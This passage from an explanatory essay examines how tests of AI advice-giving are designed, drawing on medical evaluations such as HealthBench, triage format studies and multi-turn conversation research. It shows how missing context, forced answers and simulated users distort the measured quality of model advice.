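Mentioning their circumstances may only partly protect people from this. When Kempermann and colleagues added five facts about the client to the question, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose to almost 4, still about a point below the generic score. It made no significant difference whether they chose the facts that people said they would mention or those that professionals considered most relevant, because the two lists were nearly the same. The size of the drop is uncertain because nobody checked the model that judged the answers against human experts, and a model given a list of hardships may mark down any answer that doesn't mention them.

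*LifeVal*, by Yang, Proehl and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), tests models on 169 everyday tasks from real ChatGPT users, such as managing money or finding childcare. The model can read the user's past conversations, and the user writes the marking scheme. A grader can then mark answers to a question like "What should I have for dinner?", because the model can look up what the person likes and has eaten recently. Each user had to have done the task several times and lived with the results for over a year.

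The asker's judgment is the closest thing to ground truth on questions of taste and values, but the asker can be wrong about facts. A marking scheme written by someone who believes coffee cures hypertension would reward bad advice. In LifeVal, the models' most persistent failure was giving wrong information or a wrong recommendation, and they often missed a key fact in the user's past conversations. The study tested only OpenAI's models and did not compare them with human advisers.

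Giving a model everything known about a person doesn't fully solve the problem either. *When More Data Is Not Enough* (2026) found that relevant context made a model's answers more appropriate, but irrelevant context could make them worse if the model acted on it. The answers also became less stable as context accumulated. Human advisers and models both have to work out which information to ignore.

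### Why physicians disagree about medical answers

If graders disagree because a question leaves out facts, adding those facts should make them agree more. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice, provides the best data on this. *Medmarks* (2026) describes it as 5,000 conversations, most of them generated by a language model from situations that physicians listed. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the marking criteria for each conversation. One subset uses 34 standard criteria for critical behaviour, such as sending someone to emergency care.

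In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments in which a physician decided whether an answer met one of those criteria. Physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. The analysis divided the variance in grades among its possible sources:

| Source | Share of variance in grades |
|---|---|
| Which physician graded the answer | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician applied | 15.8% |
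| Everything else | 81.8% |

Differences in strictness between physicians therefore account for very little of the variation. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the last row as pattern noise and occasion noise, but it also contains real differences in quality between answers, because the calculation has no separate term for the answer. Two physicians grading the same case disagreed roughly 22% of the time, which implies a within-case variance of 0.11 out of a total of 0.18, so only about 60% of the variance comes from physicians disagreeing about the same answer.

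A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty, which makes it possible to test the distinction between missing facts and real uncertainty in the field.

| Type of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

The odds that physicians split were 0.39 (0.28/0.72) when context was missing and 0.15 (0.132/0.868) when there was no uncertainty, a ratio of about 2.55. For real medical uncertainty the ratio was 1.01, which is essentially no effect. This is plausible because the physicians were grading answers rather than solving the medical problem, so they could agree that an answer should admit doubt even if none of them could resolve it.

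Even so, the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variance in disagreement. That figure measures how well the label predicts which cases will split, and it is low because many cases split without any missing context and most cases with missing context don't split. Better questions could still remove more than 3% of the disagreement. Physicians split on about 1,640 of the 8,526 labelled cases. If cases with missing context had split as rarely as those with no uncertainty, there would have been about 500 fewer splits, a reduction of roughly 30%. This estimate assumes that the missing context caused the difference, and nobody has tested that by supplying the context and having physicians grade again.

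### A test that forbids questions

Human advisers rarely work from a single message. A coastal engineer advising a council on a sea wall would ask what stands behind it, walk along the quay, and perhaps remember a flood that reached the hospital's generator. A test that provides a written case and requires an answer does not measure how well an adviser gathers such information or draws on local experience.

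A written case description also spares both advisers from deciding which facts matter, because whoever wrote it has already chosen them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new hospital outpatients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's own account matched the one they finally accepted. If questioning a patient contributes that much, a case description that already contains the answers favours whichever adviser is worse at asking questions.

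Forbidding a model to ask questions can also distort its score. A study in *Nature Medicine* reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. The test told the model to choose one of four lettered options, from "monitor at home" to "emergency department now", even if it would normally ask something first. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the study's cases to six other models in several formats. The 51.6% figure came from variants of just four cases, and on those four the six models' failure rate depended heavily on the format.

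| Format | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|
| Original wording and a forced letter | 17% |
| Patient's own style and a forced letter | 21% |
| Patient's own style and a free reply | 50% |

Every free reply that counted as a failure included advice to see a doctor that day. For possible diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, the typical advice was to check blood sugar and ketones at once, and to go to the emergency department if they were high or the patient couldn't check. Model judges classed this as "within 24–48 hours". Across all 60 cases, 60% of free replies gave advice that depended on something the patient had yet to report, and 37% included at least one question, but the test treated each opening reply as the final answer.

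Forcing a model to choose doesn't always make it less accurate. Across all 60 cases, the six models were right 84% of the time when they had to pick a lettered option after a patient-style message, and 79% when they replied freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected separate replies for each format, so some of the difference may come from changes in the advice rather than in how the judges scored it. They recommend letting the model ask questions, and giving it answers written in advance, before scoring its decision.

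### When a person has to supply the facts

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested language models as medical advisers to members of the public. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, 1,298 people in the UK worked on medical scenarios written by doctors. In one, a young man developed a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to name a possible condition and decide what to do, such as calling a GP or an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

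| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with a model did no better than the control group. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the models incomplete or wrong information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) adds that small changes in a question could produce very different answers, and that users struggled to tell good suggestions from bad ones in the same reply.

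All three models are now old, and the participants were acting out someone else's symptoms, which they may have described less well than their own. No group consulted a doctor, so the study can't show that human advisers help people more than models do. It does show that a model's score when it works alone can be a very poor predictor of how much it helps its users.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found a similar loss without human participants. They split tasks with checkable answers into pieces. One task began with the question of how long Jay would need to prepare for a snowball fight, and only later messages gave the rates at which he made snowballs and they melted. A simulated user, played by a small language model, revealed at most one piece per message. Fifteen models averaged 90% when they received the whole task at once and 65%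 when it arrived in pieces. The models tended to guess the missing details, give a complete answer too early, and then rely on that answer after new facts had contradicted it.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes much of the lost performance to the simulated user, who never objected when the model assumed something false. A real councillor who saw an adviser planning for a boatyard would mention the hospital. Rewriting the user's messages to make the intention clearer recovered much of the loss. Laban and colleagues, however, expect real conversations to go worse than their simulated ones, because their simulated users always revealed every necessary fact in the end. They tested models from early 2025 or before, and current ones may do better.

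In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested newer models on four medical cases that open with a vague message. In one, the patient reports vomiting and suspects food poisoning, and only later mentions diabetes and a skipped insulin injection. Three models handled each case once, and in 9 of the 12 conversations the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. A short instruction to ask first reduced that number to zero.

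That is weak evidence of a fix, because the patient's messages followed a fixed script that revealed the diabetes whether or not the model asked about it. In another version, a simulated patient disclosed medical facts only in reply to questions. Before the skipped insulin came up in the script, the diabetes had emerged in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. All the models recognised the danger once they had this information, so they had the medical knowledge but hadn't asked for the fact they needed to apply it. The study included few conversations and no doctors for comparison, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

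### Choosing a design

Each way of setting up a test measures a different part of giving advice.

| Design | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A full case description and one answer | Judgment once the facts are known | The writer of the case has already chosen the relevant facts |
| A fixed script over several messages | Response to new facts, in the same order for every adviser | The facts arrive even if the adviser never asks |
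| A simulated client who answers questions | Skill at asking | The client may be unlike real people |
| Real clients | Advice as people actually receive it | Advisers may get different information, and the test is slow and expensive |

Researchers can afford to run simulated clients thousands of times, but language models tend to be easier clients than real people. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that models trained as assistants are too cooperative and orderly when they play users, and *SimulatorArena* (2025) found them too wordy and polite. A client who volunteers every fact would hide the failure that Hua and colleagues found. Giving the simulated user a profile makes it more realistic, and *MindEval* (2025), a test of mental health support, does this with patient profiles.

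*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE system, which questioned 100 real patients by text message before their appointments at a Boston clinic. A physician watched for danger and never had to step in. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. Three clinicians who didn't know the source judged its diagnoses and treatment plans about as good overall as those of the patients' own doctors, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money.

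This study comes closer to normal practice than any written case, but the two advisers didn't have the same information. The doctors met the patients and received AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses, so their results partly reflect AMIE's questioning. The final diagnosis came from medical records eight weeks later, and AMIE's list may have influenced it too. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health problems, where missing a fact can be especially dangerous.

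Whatever the design, researchers can report scores separately for each type of asker, as Kempermann and colleagues do. A user can then look up the score for people like themselves, and an organisation can weight the scores by the people it serves. Rare types produce few test cases, so their scores are less precise. If 10 of 100 cases involve unusual askers and adviser A succeeds on three of them, the standard error of that 30% is about 14 percentage points. Testing 50 usual and 50 unusual askers cuts it to about 6 points, and the evaluator can still calculate an overall average by weighting the two groups by their real proportions.

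The council could build a small test of this kind with invented towns. For each town, an independent engineer would write down the advice that suits it and the relevant facts, such as the height of the quay, the buildings behind it, the route of the drains and the residents' views on tax. Some towns would have a boatyard on the waterfront and others a hospital. The council's engineer and the model would both start from "Is 4 metres high enough?" and exchange written messages with a clerk who answers only what they ask. The council could then compare their recommendations for each type of town and see which facts each adviser never asked about. The council would need a real town to find out what the engineer gains from walking along the quay.
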